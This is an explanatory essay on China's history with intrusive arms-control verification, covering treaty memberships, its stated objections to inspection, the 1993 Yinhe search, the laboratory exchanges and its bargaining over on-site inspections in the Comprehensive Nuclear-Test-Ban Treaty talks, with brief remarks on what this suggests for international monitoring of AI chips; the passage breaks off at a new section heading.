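# China and Intrusive Verification in Arms Control, and What Its Record Predicts for AI Monitoring

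## What is intrusive verification, and which treaties have asked China to accept it?

Verification in arms control means checking whether states are complying with a treaty they have joined. Governments can do much of this from outside, using their own satellites and other instruments. The rest requires the inspected state to admit foreign inspectors, hand over records, allow sampling or accept foreign equipment on its territory. Checks that need this kind of permission are called *intrusive verification*.

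The People's Republic of China stayed out of nearly every arms treaty of the 1960s and 1970s, began joining in the 1980s, and now belongs to the main treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. These treaties range from requiring no inspections to requiring China to open chemical plants to inspectors.

That record is now relevant to artificial intelligence because some proposals for international AI rules depend on checking where large numbers of specialised chips are and how their owners use them. Such rules would achieve little without China. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, examined half a century of nuclear monitoring for methods that AI agreements could borrow.

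### From satellites to surprise visits

The least intrusive method is *national technical means*, a state's use of its own satellites, radars and other systems to watch another state from outside, without needing permission. According to Baker, the first few nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union relied on it alone. Even this method needs a little cooperation, because a state can jam a satellite or throw nets over its mobile missiles, so treaties often ban interference and deliberate concealment. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START (the 2010 US–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons), recalled that ban as one of the earliest and easiest points to settle.

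A *declaration* is a state's formal report of its own sites, stocks or activities. Declarations help even when they are false, because a detailed lie is easier to catch than a vague one. If Russia reports only its total number of long-range missiles, an inspector has to know what is at most of its bases to disprove the figure, but if it reports the number at each base, a visit to one base can be enough. Declarations also reveal things that outsiders could not easily have established. When China ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, it declared that it had once run a small offensive chemical weapons programme, according to *China Chemical Overview* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit in Washington.

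*Fixed sensors* stay in place after inspectors leave. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks civilian nuclear material around the world, puts seals on containers and cameras in storerooms. If the seal is intact and the camera has recorded nobody, the agency can rely on its last count without repeating it. The network built for the nuclear test ban has about 300 stations that detect an explosion's shock waves or the particles it releases into the air, often from thousands of kilometres away. Because the stations can work from such distances, Baker classes the network as national technical means, though a station inside a country still needs that country's consent.

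The most demanding sensors were at the gates of missile factories. At three assembly plants, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other post 30 monitors, who lived nearby and used fences, cameras and motion detectors to watch the perimeter around the clock. The monitors never entered the plant, but anything large enough to hold a banned missile had to leave through a few designated exits, where they could measure it, weigh it or, when necessary, X-ray it.

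An *on-site inspection* is a visit by foreign or international inspectors to a place on the inspected state's territory. *Routine* inspections go to declared sites, on a schedule or under a yearly quota. Inspectors count objects, measure them with tape measures, tip cans of nuclear material to test their weight, and take a few samples for the laboratory. The IAEA calls its accounting and inspections *safeguards*, which are meant to show that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors normally return every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. Under New START, each side could make up to 18 short-notice visits a year to the other's nuclear bases, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*.

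Host countries worry that inspectors will see more than the treaty covers. The usual answer is *managed access*, a set of rules that lets the host hide secrets unrelated to the treaty. Hosts also commonly escort inspectors. Under START I, the 1991 US–Soviet treaty on long-range weapons, the host accompanied inspectors throughout, controlled their travel and checked their instruments for anything that could be used for spying.

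In a *challenge inspection*, a state that suspects another of a violation demands a visit at short notice, possibly to a place the host never declared. Routine visits do not cover such places. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors could go only to declared facilities, and Iraq built others without declaring them. The IAEA responded with the *Additional Protocol*, a supplementary agreement that a state may sign with the agency. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021), the standard version lets inspectors request "complementary access" with at least 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site, and take environmental samples there.

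Baker treats complementary access as a kind of challenge inspection, but governments will notice a difference in who makes the request. IAEA staff request complementary access, whereas another state, quite possibly a rival, requests a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

This ranking by intrusiveness is rough. Stationing thirty foreign inspectors beside a missile factory is surely more intrusive than a day's visit to a reactor.

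### Counting silos and counting warheads

Some limits can be verified without on-site access. A missile silo is a large hole in the ground with a heavy lid. It takes a long time to build and never moves, so two states that agree to cap their silos can count each other's by satellite.

If they want to cap warheads instead, the view from above isn't enough, because many missiles can carry several warheads, hidden under the nose cone, and the silo looks the same however many there are. START I got around part of the problem by assigning each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, so inspectors only had to confirm that a given missile carried no more than that. The stricter New START required each side to state the actual number on every missile, which inspectors could then check in person, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains.

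New START shows what can happen to a warhead limit when on-site inspections stop. Russia stopped hosting inspections and sending data updates and notifications, while publicly promising to respect the treaty's limits. In its *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025), the U.S. State Department said the United States could not determine whether Russia had stayed within its limit of 1,550 deployed warheads throughout 2024, because Russia had been close to the limit at its last update and had since withheld the information needed to check. American satellites were still overhead all that time. New START has since expired, and both countries could load more warheads onto their forces fairly quickly, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Photographs of silos would be a poor guide to whether they had.

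### China's place in the treaties

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the air, in space and under water. China has never joined that treaty. Its government issued a statement in 1963 demanding the complete prohibition and destruction of all nuclear weapons, a position that China's State Council Information Office (1995) still cited with pride in a white paper. China tested its first bomb in October 1964. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, recognised China as one of five nuclear-weapon states, but China did not join until 1992. It called the treaty discriminatory and sent nobody to a review conference until 1990, as Meier and Staack (2022) recount in *Engaging China on Multilateral Arms Control*. China had no part in the limits on missiles and launchers that Washington and Moscow negotiated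 with each other in the 1970s.

The one exception to the absence is a protocol to the treaty that keeps nuclear weapons out of Latin America, which China signed in August 1973. It deposited its ratification the following June. China promised to respect the zone and not to use nuclear weapons against its members, but the protocol gave nobody the right to inspect anything in China.

China took its seat in the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body where states negotiate arms treaties, in 1980. Meier and Staack date the real change to the mid-1980s and link it to the opening of the Chinese economy. By their account, China had largely caught up within about ten years.

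A state *signs* a treaty to state its intention to join, and *ratification* then binds it. A state that joins after the signature period *accedes*, which has the effect of both steps. The dates for China's treaties come mainly from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *List of Arms Control, Disarmament and Non-Proliferation Treaties that China has Joined* (2008), with exact days from the IAEA's legal record and from UNRCPD, the United Nations' disarmament centre for Asia and the Pacific. NTI's sheet on China's memberships has a blank for the 1963 treaty.

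| Agreement and purpose | Has China joined? | Has China ratified? | Access it requires in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963: bans nuclear tests except underground | No | No | None; states watch from outside |
| Latin American nuclear-weapon-free zone, Protocol II: nuclear powers respect the zone | Signed August 1973 | June 1974 | None |
| Conference on Disarmament: negotiates arms treaties | Took part from 1980 | Not a treaty | None |
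| Antarctic Treaty: keeps Antarctica peaceful | June 1983 | By accession | None inside China |
| Outer Space Treaty: keeps nuclear weapons out of orbit | December 1983 | By accession | None inside China |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972: bans biological weapons | November 1984 | By accession | None; the treaty has no verification system |
| IAEA safeguards agreement: checks that listed civilian nuclear material stays put | Signed September 1988 | In force 18 September 1989 | Inspections at civilian sites that China lists and the IAEA selects |
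| Seabed Treaty: keeps nuclear weapons off the ocean floor | February 1991 | By accession | None inside China |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968: stops the spread of nuclear weapons | 9 March 1992 | By accession | None for a nuclear-weapon state |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993: bans chemical weapons | Signed January 1993 | 25 April 1997 | Declarations, routine inspections, challenge inspections |
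| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996: bans all nuclear explosions | Signed 24 September 1996 | No | Monitoring stations; on-site inspections only once in force |
| IAEA Additional Protocol: helps the agency find undeclared nuclear work | Signed 31 December 1998 | In force 28 March 2002 | Reports on nuclear dealings with states that have no nuclear weapons; no visits |

Official lists can blur the difference between signing a treaty and ratifying it. The annex to *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), by China's State Council Information Office, includes the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty among the treaties that China "has joined", but China has signed that treaty and not ratified it.

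Treaty membership is also a weak guide to access. The clearest example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards but leaves the five nuclear-weapon states free to refuse them. All five made voluntary offers to accept safeguards. China announced its offer in 1985, and the IAEA's *Accord du 20 septembre 1988 entre la République populaire de Chine* (1989), the French text of the agreement, sets out the terms. China lists the peaceful installations that are open to safeguards and may add or remove sites as it sees fit. The agency chooses from this list. Each inspector needs China's consent, although the IAEA's Board of Governors can take up the matter if repeated refusals obstruct the work. Either side may end the agreement with six months' notice. Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament project, counted three Chinese facilities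 under safeguards in its 2020 report: a power reactor, a research reactor and an enrichment plant.

By the James Martin Center's dates, China was the first of the five nuclear-weapon states to bring an Additional Protocol into force, two years ahead of Britain and France and nearly seven ahead of the United States. (Some accounts put Russia's in 2000, which would make China second; the Center gives October 2007.) But each of the five wrote its own version. *A Comparison of the Additional Protocols of the Five Nuclear Weapon States* (Uribe, Sandoval and colleagues, 2009) shows that China's omits Articles 4 to 9 of the standard text, which contain all the provisions for complementary access and wide-area sampling. China's version only requires it to report, mostly on nuclear trade and cooperation with states that have no nuclear weapons.

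Russia also left out complementary access, so China is not an outlier. Britain and France kept it but limited their protocols to activities that involve states without nuclear weapons. The United States kept the full text but added an exclusion for anything of direct national security significance, which it can invoke without giving the IAEA a reason. None of the five has accepted the full protocol without such limits, as dozens of other countries have.

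China has also agreed to checks on conventional forces. The chapter *Arms Control and Disarmament* in its 1998 defence white paper describes an agreement on troops in border areas under which the parties exchange military data and "monitor and verify" its implementation.

The Chemical Weapons Convention applies the same inspection duties to China as to every other member, and China had received 701 inspections by the end of 2024, according to its State Council Information Office. It is also the only treaty now in force under which another government could demand entry to a site in China that Beijing had not offered to open. The test ban treaty would create a second such right, but it cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it, and China and the United States are among those that have not.

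## Why has Beijing resisted inspection, by its own account and by scholars'?

The Chinese government has set out its arms control policy in three white papers, issued in 1995, 2005 and 2025. Neither the first nor the latest has a chapter on verification. Remarks relevant to inspection appear in passages about treaties, transparency and the conduct of other countries.

### The stated principles

Beijing's first reason is sovereignty. In 1995 China's State Council Information Office, the cabinet's press office, wrote that arms control "must not impair the independence and sovereignty of any nation" and must not involve force or interference in a country's internal affairs. China has admitted chemical weapons inspectors hundreds of times, so it doesn't apply this principle literally, though a literal reading could exclude almost any inspection. Its working rule seems to be that a government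 may consent to inspectors by joining a treaty, but nobody may force them on it.

In its 1995 white paper, Beijing accuses the major nuclear powers of aiming discriminatory controls at developing countries while dumping advanced weapons on the world market. The complaint about discrimination is older than the white papers. According to Gallagher (2019), in *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability*, one of the earliest aims of US–Soviet arms control was to keep China from getting nuclear weapons, and the Kennedy administration considered preventive military action. When Washington, Moscow and London began negotiating a test ban in 1958, Beijing assumed they wanted to preserve their monopoly. It had no standing to object at the United Nations, where Taiwan held China's seat. After its first test in 1964, Beijing called the partial test ban "a big fraud to fool the people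 of the world" (The Foreign Service Journal, 2026).

China has also consistently held that the states with the largest arsenals should disarm first. In 1995 it said that these states bear a special responsibility, and that preventing the spread of weapons is not an end in itself. In 2025 China's State Council Information Office asked them for deep cuts that are verifiable, irreversible and legally binding, after which the other nuclear powers would join talks "when conditions are ripe". This order of steps implies something close to the view that verification is no substitute for disarmament, though neither document says so. On this reading, inspectors confirm cuts, and the countries with the most to cut should receive them first.

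The 1995 paper does not mention the objection that powerful states use inspections to spy. Neither do the sections on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in the 2025 paper, although the government complains elsewhere in it about foreign espionage in cyberspace. Chinese diplomats did make the argument in negotiations. Gallagher reports that in the test ban talks of the 1990s they wanted tighter rules for starting an on-site inspection because they feared that powerful countries would use the visits for espionage. She adds that Americans have long demanded transparency from closed countries partly to find out where their weapons and troops are. The white papers may omit the objection because they are addressed to the world, which makes them an awkward place to discuss what the government would rather keep hidden.

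### What changed between 1995 and 2025

The most visible change is the range of subjects. According to the comparison of the three editions in Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, the government wrote in 1995 mainly about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and about its own troop cuts and low military spending. In 2005 it added sections on missiles and on an arms race in outer space, and in 2025 a full chapter on space, cyberspace, artificial intelligence and technology controls. The 2005 paper also added the term "new security concept", meaning mutual trust, mutual benefit, equality and coordination, according to China Daily's *Full text of White Paper on Arms Control* (2005).

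China's position on transparency also changed, though this drew less notice. In 1995 it held that all countries should decide on transparency measures through equal consultation and then carry them out voluntarily. In 2025 it wrote, about nuclear weapons in particular, that each country should practise transparency voluntarily and "in accordance with their national conditions". This wording no longer mentions consultation. The government added that openness about intentions and policies matters most at present, and it called its own no-first-use pledge the most practical form of transparency. Mokry (2026), in *China's Expanding Arms Control Agenda and East Asian Security*, interprets this as making transparency a matter of national discretion, with no duty to reciprocate.

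China has been more secretive about some military matters than others. The 1995 paper gives the size of the armed forces before and after the cuts of the 1980s (4.238 million, then 3.199 million by 1990), the number of tanks and aircraft withdrawn from service, and a breakdown of the 1994 defence budget. Neither it nor its successor thirty years later gives the number of nuclear warheads.

China's language on treaties that bind everyone became firmer. In 1995 it promised only to join discussions on strengthening verification of the Biological Weapons Convention. By 2025 it was advocating a legally binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism, and it supported an internationally verifiable ban on producing nuclear material for weapons. Neither agreement exists, so China hasn't yet had to accept inspections under them. Mokry notes that the 2025 paper contains no limits or verification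 measures for China's own nuclear forces.

### The *Yinhe*, 1993

In the summer of 1993, American officials told Beijing they had intelligence that the Chinese container ship *Yinhe* was taking to Iran thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride, which are ingredients for mustard gas and nerve agents. China denied it. The US Navy shadowed the ship, ports in the region refused it entry, and it waited in international waters for about three weeks.

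China eventually agreed to an inspection at the Saudi port of Dammam. Saudi officials ran it, American specialists took part as their technical advisers, and Chinese representatives attended. The inspectors found neither chemical on board. Washington declined to apologise, saying it had acted in good faith on the intelligence it had.

This accusation was wrong, but American suspicion of Chinese cargoes had some basis. In the 1980s China sold heavy water to India and approved exports of small research reactors to Iran. Gallagher writes that in the early years of economic reform, the government lacked the motivation, knowledge and legal authority to control such sales by its new trading companies.

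No treaty governed the search because the Chemical Weapons Convention was not yet in force. The two governments had no agreed procedure, no neutral body to weigh the evidence beforehand and no penalty for a false alarm. They agreed to hold the search in a third country's port, with that country's officials in charge.

This would understandably sour Chinese officials on inspections that another state demands. A rival accused China on secret evidence, China had to open the containers to clear itself, and the accuser faced no penalty for being wrong. But the inspection cleared China after weeks of denials had failed to, so a government could also conclude that a quick, impartial inspection is the best protection an innocent state has. The 1995 white paper, published two years later, does not mention the *Yinhe*, so it does not show which lesson Beijing drew.

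### The laboratories and the Cox Report

Chinese and American nuclear scientists first made contact through civilian physics in the 1970s. According to the Foreign Service Journal, the Chinese nuclear physicist Yang Fujia visited the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos with a delegation in 1978. He later arranged for scientists and intelligence staff from Los Alamos and the US Department of Energy to tour nearly all of China's nuclear weapon facilities, from research reactors in the mountains of Sichuan to the test site at Lop Nur. In return, the Americans offered what they knew about accounting for nuclear material and about monitoring and verifying arms agreements.

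In the 1990s this became an organised programme between the two countries' weapons laboratories. Siegfried Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, led the American side. The programme aimed to help keep Chinese weapons secure and to draw China further into international agreements on nuclear weapons, which Beijing had until recently distrusted. Scientists discussed technical problems and ran demonstration projects. No treaty required China to take part, and neither side had to reveal its warheads.

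In May 1999 a select committee of the US House of Representatives, led by the Republican congressman Christopher Cox, published a report accusing China of stealing design information on the most advanced American warheads. The committee treated scientific exchanges with the US national laboratories as one of the openings for espionage, and the outcry ended the exchange programme. Several American specialists, including the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, disputed the report's evidence, but the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, still calls the espionage "apparently quite successful".

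American aircraft had just bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war over Kosovo, and Beijing suspended military exchanges in protest. But the laboratory visits, in which Chinese hosts had shown their sites to a rival's weapons scientists, ended because American politicians thought China was gaining too much from the relationship.

### Intentions before numbers

The bluntest explanation for China's record is that it sees nothing to gain from limiting its own forces. Elbridge Colby, a Pentagon official early in the first Trump administration, called the Chinese "uninterested in meaningful steps" towards the nuclear measures that Washington and Moscow had worked out. Gallagher quotes him but disagrees. China accepted a ban on its own nuclear tests, and she argues that it made such concessions when its leaders believed other nuclear powers were moving towards Chinese ideas about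 security.

Gallagher's own explanation starts with the different things each side wants to know about the other. American officials look at capabilities, including how many weapons there are, where they are, and how likely an inspection is to catch cheating. Chinese officials want to know first whether the United States regards their country as an adversary or a partner. They give more weight than Washington does to declared intentions and less to weapons counts. Gallagher draws here on a group of American and Chinese specialists, brought together by the Union of Concerned Scientists, who observed that Chinese culture ties an obligation more to the general relationship between the parties than to the details of a contract.

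The two sides therefore expect trust to develop at different stages. In the military contacts of the 1990s, by Gallagher's account, the Americans assumed that confidence would grow from successful cooperation on specific problems. The Chinese assumed that the two governments should clarify their intentions and agree on general principles before cooperating on specifics. In talks on inspection, then, an American negotiator will offer visits to build trust, while a Chinese negotiator may reasonably think that visits make sense only once some trust exists.

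Gallagher also reports a consensus among Chinese security experts that verification is an integral part of an arms control treaty. They are warier of disclosure outside a binding agreement. If that is right, China is being consistent when it admits hundreds of chemical inspectors under a treaty but refuses to publish its warhead numbers when the United States asks for them without one.

Culture alone can't explain China's resistance to inspection, and Gallagher calls the choice between national interest and strategic culture a false dichotomy. China gave up a good deal of secrecy when it had something to gain. To attract foreign capital and apply for aid, it began regularly reporting data that it had withheld from its own public. Joining the IAEA in 1984 required it to collect and hand over sensitive information about nuclear exports. The nuclear industry pressed the government to join the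 Non-Proliferation Treaty because Washington had made membership a condition for full nuclear trade.

Part of her account is also dated. She presented China's small arsenal as the product of a settled philosophy about what nuclear weapons are for, and noted in 2019 that China had "not (yet)" begun a major build-up. By December 2025 the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* described "significant arsenal upgrades and expansion". The article interprets the expansion as an effort to strengthen a defensive posture, and suggests that an end to China's secrecy about its arsenal could even signal a move away from that posture. That may be right, but if Chinese views about how many weapons are enough could change within a few years, other preferences thought to be deep might change too.

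### When access shows too much

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, two American political scientists, explain why arms control is so rare anywhere, so their account does not depend on a theory of Chinese thinking. According to Daley's (2026) summary in *Proving the Negative*, states need enough transparency to judge whether a rival is complying, but giving a rival the access that provides it can reveal weaknesses the rival could exploit in a later crisis or war.

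Suppose two rivals would both be better off with a limit of ten missiles each. Neither will sign unless it can tell whether the other has built an eleventh, so each must admit the other's inspectors. Inspectors who confirm that a base holds ten missiles will also learn where they are, how the base protects them and how quickly crews can move them, which is what an attacker would want to know in a war. The deal therefore needs a level of access that reassures the visitor without endangering the host. For some weapons there may be no such level, and then the two governments will go without a limit they both wanted, even if neither was planning to cheat.

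The difficulty is greatest when surveillance from outside is not enough and when permitted and forbidden work share a building. Daley illustrates this with a comparison by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Satellites can count missile silos, but a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may be full of commercial secrets unrelated to weapons.

The tours of China's weapons sites fit this argument closely. According to The Foreign Service Journal, what visitors learned about the geology and depth of the Chinese test tunnels later allowed the United States to estimate the yields of Chinese weapons more precisely. How strongly an explosion shakes the ground depends on the rock and the depth, so someone who knows both can estimate the bomb's yield from seismic records. The Chinese hosts may not have foreseen this use. Daley warns of a similar risk in AI monitoring,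 where an inspected state has to account for what a rival may later infer from stored data as its methods improve.

Coe and Vaynman's argument also fits the American reaction in 1999, when members of Congress decided that contact meant to promote arms control was leaking US warhead designs. It counts in the argument's favour that it covers both Beijing and Washington. China's worry about spying doesn't need a special Chinese cause, and Moscow had the same worry long before. In early 1963, Daley recalls, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed three inspections a year under a comprehensive test ban, and Washington asked for seven. The talks failed to produce a comprehensive ban, partly because every visit was also an opportunity for espionage.

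The argument does less to explain why the tours happened at all. If exposure were China's only concern, US intelligence staff should have been the last people it invited to Lop Nur. The hosts surely agreed to the tours partly because they received expertise in return. They also chose the guests and the route, and could stop the tours whenever they liked.

The *Yinhe* case hardly fits Coe and Vaynman's argument. Containers on a merchant ship hold few military secrets, and the search exposed no weakness that an attacker could use. If China had mainly feared exposure, it could have opened the containers at once with little risk, but the ship spent weeks at sea. China stood to lose the principle that the United States could not stop a Chinese ship on suspicion and have it searched. However, Coe and Vaynman's argument concerns the monitoring of arms agreements, and no agreement was in force.

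The episodes suggest that Beijing cares about who controls the terms at least as much as about what visitors see. It invited rivals into its weapons complex but balked when a rival demanded to see ordinary cargo. The nuclear safeguards agreement fits the same pattern, since China controls the list of sites. Chemical inspections fit less well, because China can't decline them. But an international body sends the inspectors under rules that bind every member alike, and no government has ever demanded a challenge inspection anywhere.

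### Sincere, convenient or both?

Gallagher proposes that an official explanation is more likely to be valid the more consistent the government's words and actions are across issues and over time. China's results on this test are mixed.

China's position in the test ban talks is some evidence that its objections were sincere. It argued that the treaty's monitoring system should include imaging satellites, which the United States, already having its own, thought unnecessarily expensive. Unless China expected a refusal, which is possible, a government that only wanted weak verification would have had no reason to ask for satellites that could photograph its own territory. The proposal fits China's complaint that a few rich countries could watch everyone else while the rest depended on whatever monitoring the treaty supplied. China's decision to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 also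 matches its earlier statements. It had said for years that the superpowers should make cuts first, and it joined after they had agreed to large ones, though it was also under commercial pressure to join.

The 1982 offer on disarmament points the other way. China said that if the superpowers halved their arsenals and stopped testing, improving and producing nuclear weapons, it would stop those activities too and join talks on further reductions. American and Russian stockpiles have since fallen by far more than half, but the two countries never stopped improving their weapons, so Beijing can fairly say that its terms remain unmet. Its present formula, however, is that the other nuclear powers will join when conditions are ripe, which no longer sets any condition an outsider could measure. The principle of voluntary transparency is similarly convenient, since a state can disclose nothing and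 still comply with it. Mokry observes that this approach preserves ambiguity and leaves China free to continue modernising its forces.

The sites that China has opened are poor evidence of whether its fear of spying is sincere. A government that honestly fears spies and one that uses them as an excuse will both admit inspectors to ordinary chemical plants and keep them out of missile bases.

Better evidence would come from an offer that removes the stated objection. An inspected state needs what Vaynman calls demonstrable control over collected information, meaning that it can check for itself what the inspectors learn and keep. For instance, Chinese engineers might help build and test an instrument that reports only whether an object is a warhead. If Beijing's concern is espionage, such an instrument ought to soften its position, at least within a treaty that binds the other side equally.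 If Beijing met each solution with a new objection, espionage would look like a pretext. The laboratory programme was a natural place to try this, but it ended before anyone could learn how Beijing would respond.

Records of Chinese officials' internal debates over the test ban or the *Yinhe* could also help show whether they privately worried about spies or raised the concern only after deciding to refuse inspection, but those records are closed. Even *China's Approach to Arms Control Verification* (Zhao 2022), a comprehensive review of mainstream Chinese thinking on the subject, relies on publicly available sources.

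## How did China bargain over inspections in the test ban treaty, and why has it not ratified?

The Conference on Disarmament negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty between January 1994 and August 1996. China, which had stayed out of the 1963 partial ban, took part from start to finish. Two accounts cover its role in detail. Rebecca Johnson reported from Geneva throughout the talks and later interviewed the main negotiators, including China's, for her history, *Unfinished Business* (Johnson 2009). Zou Yunhua gives a Chinese view in *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a study from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC). Zou is more sympathetic to the Chinese delegation, but both agree that its two firmest demands late in the talks were safeguards against the abuse of inspections and a requirement that every state able to test a bomb join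 before the treaty took effect.

In June 1993 Chinese weapons experts told a group of American arms control specialists that a test ban would only freeze the superiority of the United States and Russia, according to notes kept by the Federation of American Scientists. The Acronym Institute, the British group that Johnson co-founded, reported that China and France both prevented the negotiations from finishing early. China wanted to continue testing, and France wanted to keep that option open until its 1995 presidential election. In 1996 the Austrian delegate to the Conference on Disarmament appealed to China as the only country that still intended to test.

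### Whose evidence counts

Under the treaty, a state that wants an on-site inspection takes its request to the Executive Council, a 51-member governing board. The negotiators disagreed about what evidence the state could bring.

The United States wanted inspection requests to be able to draw on any kind of information, including the findings of its own intelligence agencies. Its delegates often cited Iraq, whose well-developed nuclear programme had gone undiscovered until 1991. China wanted requests to rest only on the treaty's own monitoring network, arguing that national technical means were "inherently selective, arbitrary and subjective". China's chief negotiator, Sha Zukang, complained of a "self-assumed mandate as a 'world police'". China and Pakistan both said false American intelligence had already harmed them, and the fruitless search of the *Yinhe* had taken place only a few years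 earlier. In September 1995 China told the conference it would not accept an inspection triggered by national technical means.

Each side called the point a treaty-breaker, and other states looked for a compromise. France suggested that a request could draw on either source, with each given a different weight. Iran, until then one of the firmest opponents of using national intelligence, proposed letting it supplement the network's data. Russia would accept the kinds of data the network collected but wanted to bar intercepted communications and reports from human agents.

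The Dutch chairman, Jaap Ramaker, settled the matter in his draft of 28 June 1996. Under it, a state may use any relevant information, including national technical means, if this is consistent with "generally recognised principles of international law". Negotiators understood this phrase to exclude espionage. To reassure China and others, Ramaker also stated for the record that verification would use objective information and respect sovereignty.

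China lost most of this argument. An American satellite image can support an inspection request, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV* treats national technical means as a recognised way for members to check compliance. China did get spying excluded, at least on paper, but the exclusion doesn't list any forbidden sources, so the Council might well have to argue over a particular intercept or photograph before voting.

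### How many votes

Delegates called the two voting systems "red light" and "green light". Under a red light, a requested inspection goes ahead unless the Council votes to stop it. Under a green light, it goes ahead only if the Council votes for it. Iran's draft of February 1996 used a red light for the first stage of an inspection, and stopping it would have required three quarters of the Council, or 39 of 51 members.

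China wanted inspections to require approval by a two-thirds majority, or 34 votes. The United States wanted simple decisions and quick access, because some of the evidence of an underground explosion fades within days. Ramaker's draft of 28 May proposed approval by a simple majority, which is 26 votes if every member takes part. The Americans said they could accept this, but Sha said China would not. He argued that the draft itself distinguished procedural questions, which a simple majority could decide, from matters of substance, and that sending inspectors into a country was plainly a matter of substance. The treaty does make this distinction in its rules for the full conference of members, where decisions on substance need consensus if possible and otherwise two thirds of those voting (treaty text reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026).

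Britain, France and Russia told the United States that they could accept a three-fifths majority. Sha lowered his demand to that figure, insisted on settling the matter directly with the Americans, and said that China could not sign without a change. India was by then moving toward rejecting the treaty, and the United States did not want China to follow. Although it had insisted that nobody reopen the chairman's text, it agreed to a change requiring "at least 30 affirmative votes" for an inspection, halfway between 26 and 34. This was the only substantive amendment to the June draft.

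The four extra votes protect China more than their number may suggest. China feared that the United States and its allies would outnumber it on the Council. North America and Western Europe hold ten seats and Eastern Europe seven. China's own group, which covers South-East Asia, the Pacific and the Far East, holds eight, including any seat China has. If every member of the first two groups and all seven others in China's group voted to inspect China, there would be 24 votes in favour. Under the May draft, Washington would then have needed two more votes from Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and South Asia, but under the final text it needs six. An abstention also helps the suspected state, because only votes in favour count.

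China gave up more on speed. It had proposed up to three days of compulsory consultation, then up to three weeks of consideration and preparation before a first visit. The treaty allows no more than a week between the request and the inspectors' arrival. In a separate argument about sensors, China's experts pointed out that the radioactive gas xenon-133 disappears after about two weeks, so inspectors on China's timetable could have arrived too late to find it.

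India, Pakistan and Israel shared China's wish to make inspections rare and slow, and to use them only as a last resort. Israel, usually close to Washington, wanted ten days of compulsory consultation and the right to keep inspectors out of sensitive places, because it feared that hostile neighbours would use the treaty to get into its nuclear site at Dimona.

### Explosions for peaceful purposes

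China also wanted an exemption for "peaceful nuclear explosions", which engineers had once hoped to use for work such as mining. The United States and the Soviet Union had both abandoned their programmes, which had produced few economic benefits. Sha argued that a populous developing country short of energy and minerals could not permanently give up a promising technology. China proposed that only the five recognised nuclear powers could carry out such explosions, under strict international monitoring. Almost everyone else opposed the exemption, because the same device could be used as a weapon and its designers would learn much the same from a peaceful explosion as from a weapons test.

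India, which had set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion in 1974, then proposed adding states that had already conducted such an explosion. This embarrassed China, which did not want to help its rival move closer to the status of a nuclear power. Pakistan opposed the whole idea, despite its friendship with China.

For two years most delegates took China's demand for an exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions to be a bargaining chip. They became less sure as Beijing kept committing effort and prestige to it. An Iranian draft of February 1996 would have allowed such an explosion if four fifths of members agreed, and some opponents were ready to accept that until campaigners and other delegates pointed out that it could allow weapons research. On 6 June Sha offered to accept a temporary ban that would be reconsidered at each review of the treaty. Canada then worked out the final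 wording with the Chinese delegation.

The treaty bans peaceful nuclear explosions along with all others, but any member may ask a review conference to consider allowing them. If the conference agrees by consensus, it can recommend an amendment, which then needs consensus at a second conference. A single objection at either stage can stop it. China could still say it had kept the possibility open, and Johnson regards the wording as a face-saving formula.

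### Which sensors

On the monitoring network, China asked for more than the others in some respects and less in others.

| Sensor | China's opening position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites owned by the treaty's organisation | Wanted them | Left out; members may supply data from their own or commercial satellites |
| About 60 ground stations to catch the electromagnetic pulse of an explosion high in the air | Wanted them | Left out, partly for fear that lightning would cause false alarms |
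| Infrasound stations, which pick up very low sound waves from explosions in the air | Thought the first two would make them unnecessary | 60 stations |
| Detectors for noble gases, such as xenon, that leak from underground tests | Wanted to wait for more study; accepted their use during inspections | Detectors at 40 of the 80 stations that sample the air for radioactivity |
| Extra stations near the nuclear powers' test sites, a late Russian proposal | Opposed them | A seismic station in Kazakhstan moved closer to the Chinese border |

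Cost explains some of this. Most delegations thought a dedicated satellite system far too expensive, and China made the same objection to the gas detectors. But China's list also favoured sensors that monitor the sky, while the gas detectors matter most for underground tests. These include *decoupled* tests, in which a state sets off the bomb in a large cavity to muffle its shock. China had no evident reason to want close monitoring near Lop Nur, its test site. It objected that Lop Nur was already monitored more closely than the global average and that the system should treat all states equally. Johnson remarks that this ignored how much better the five nuclear powers were than the average state at conducting and hiding tests.

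The United States brokered the arrangement for the Kazakh station, which moved instruments closer to Lop Nur without China having to agree to a new station on its own territory.

Zou acknowledges that China was not entirely satisfied with the treaty but accepted it as the best result available. The record supports this. China made large concessions on sensors, intelligence and peaceful explosions, and its clearest win was on the vote that decides whether foreign inspectors may enter at all.

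### How an inspection would run

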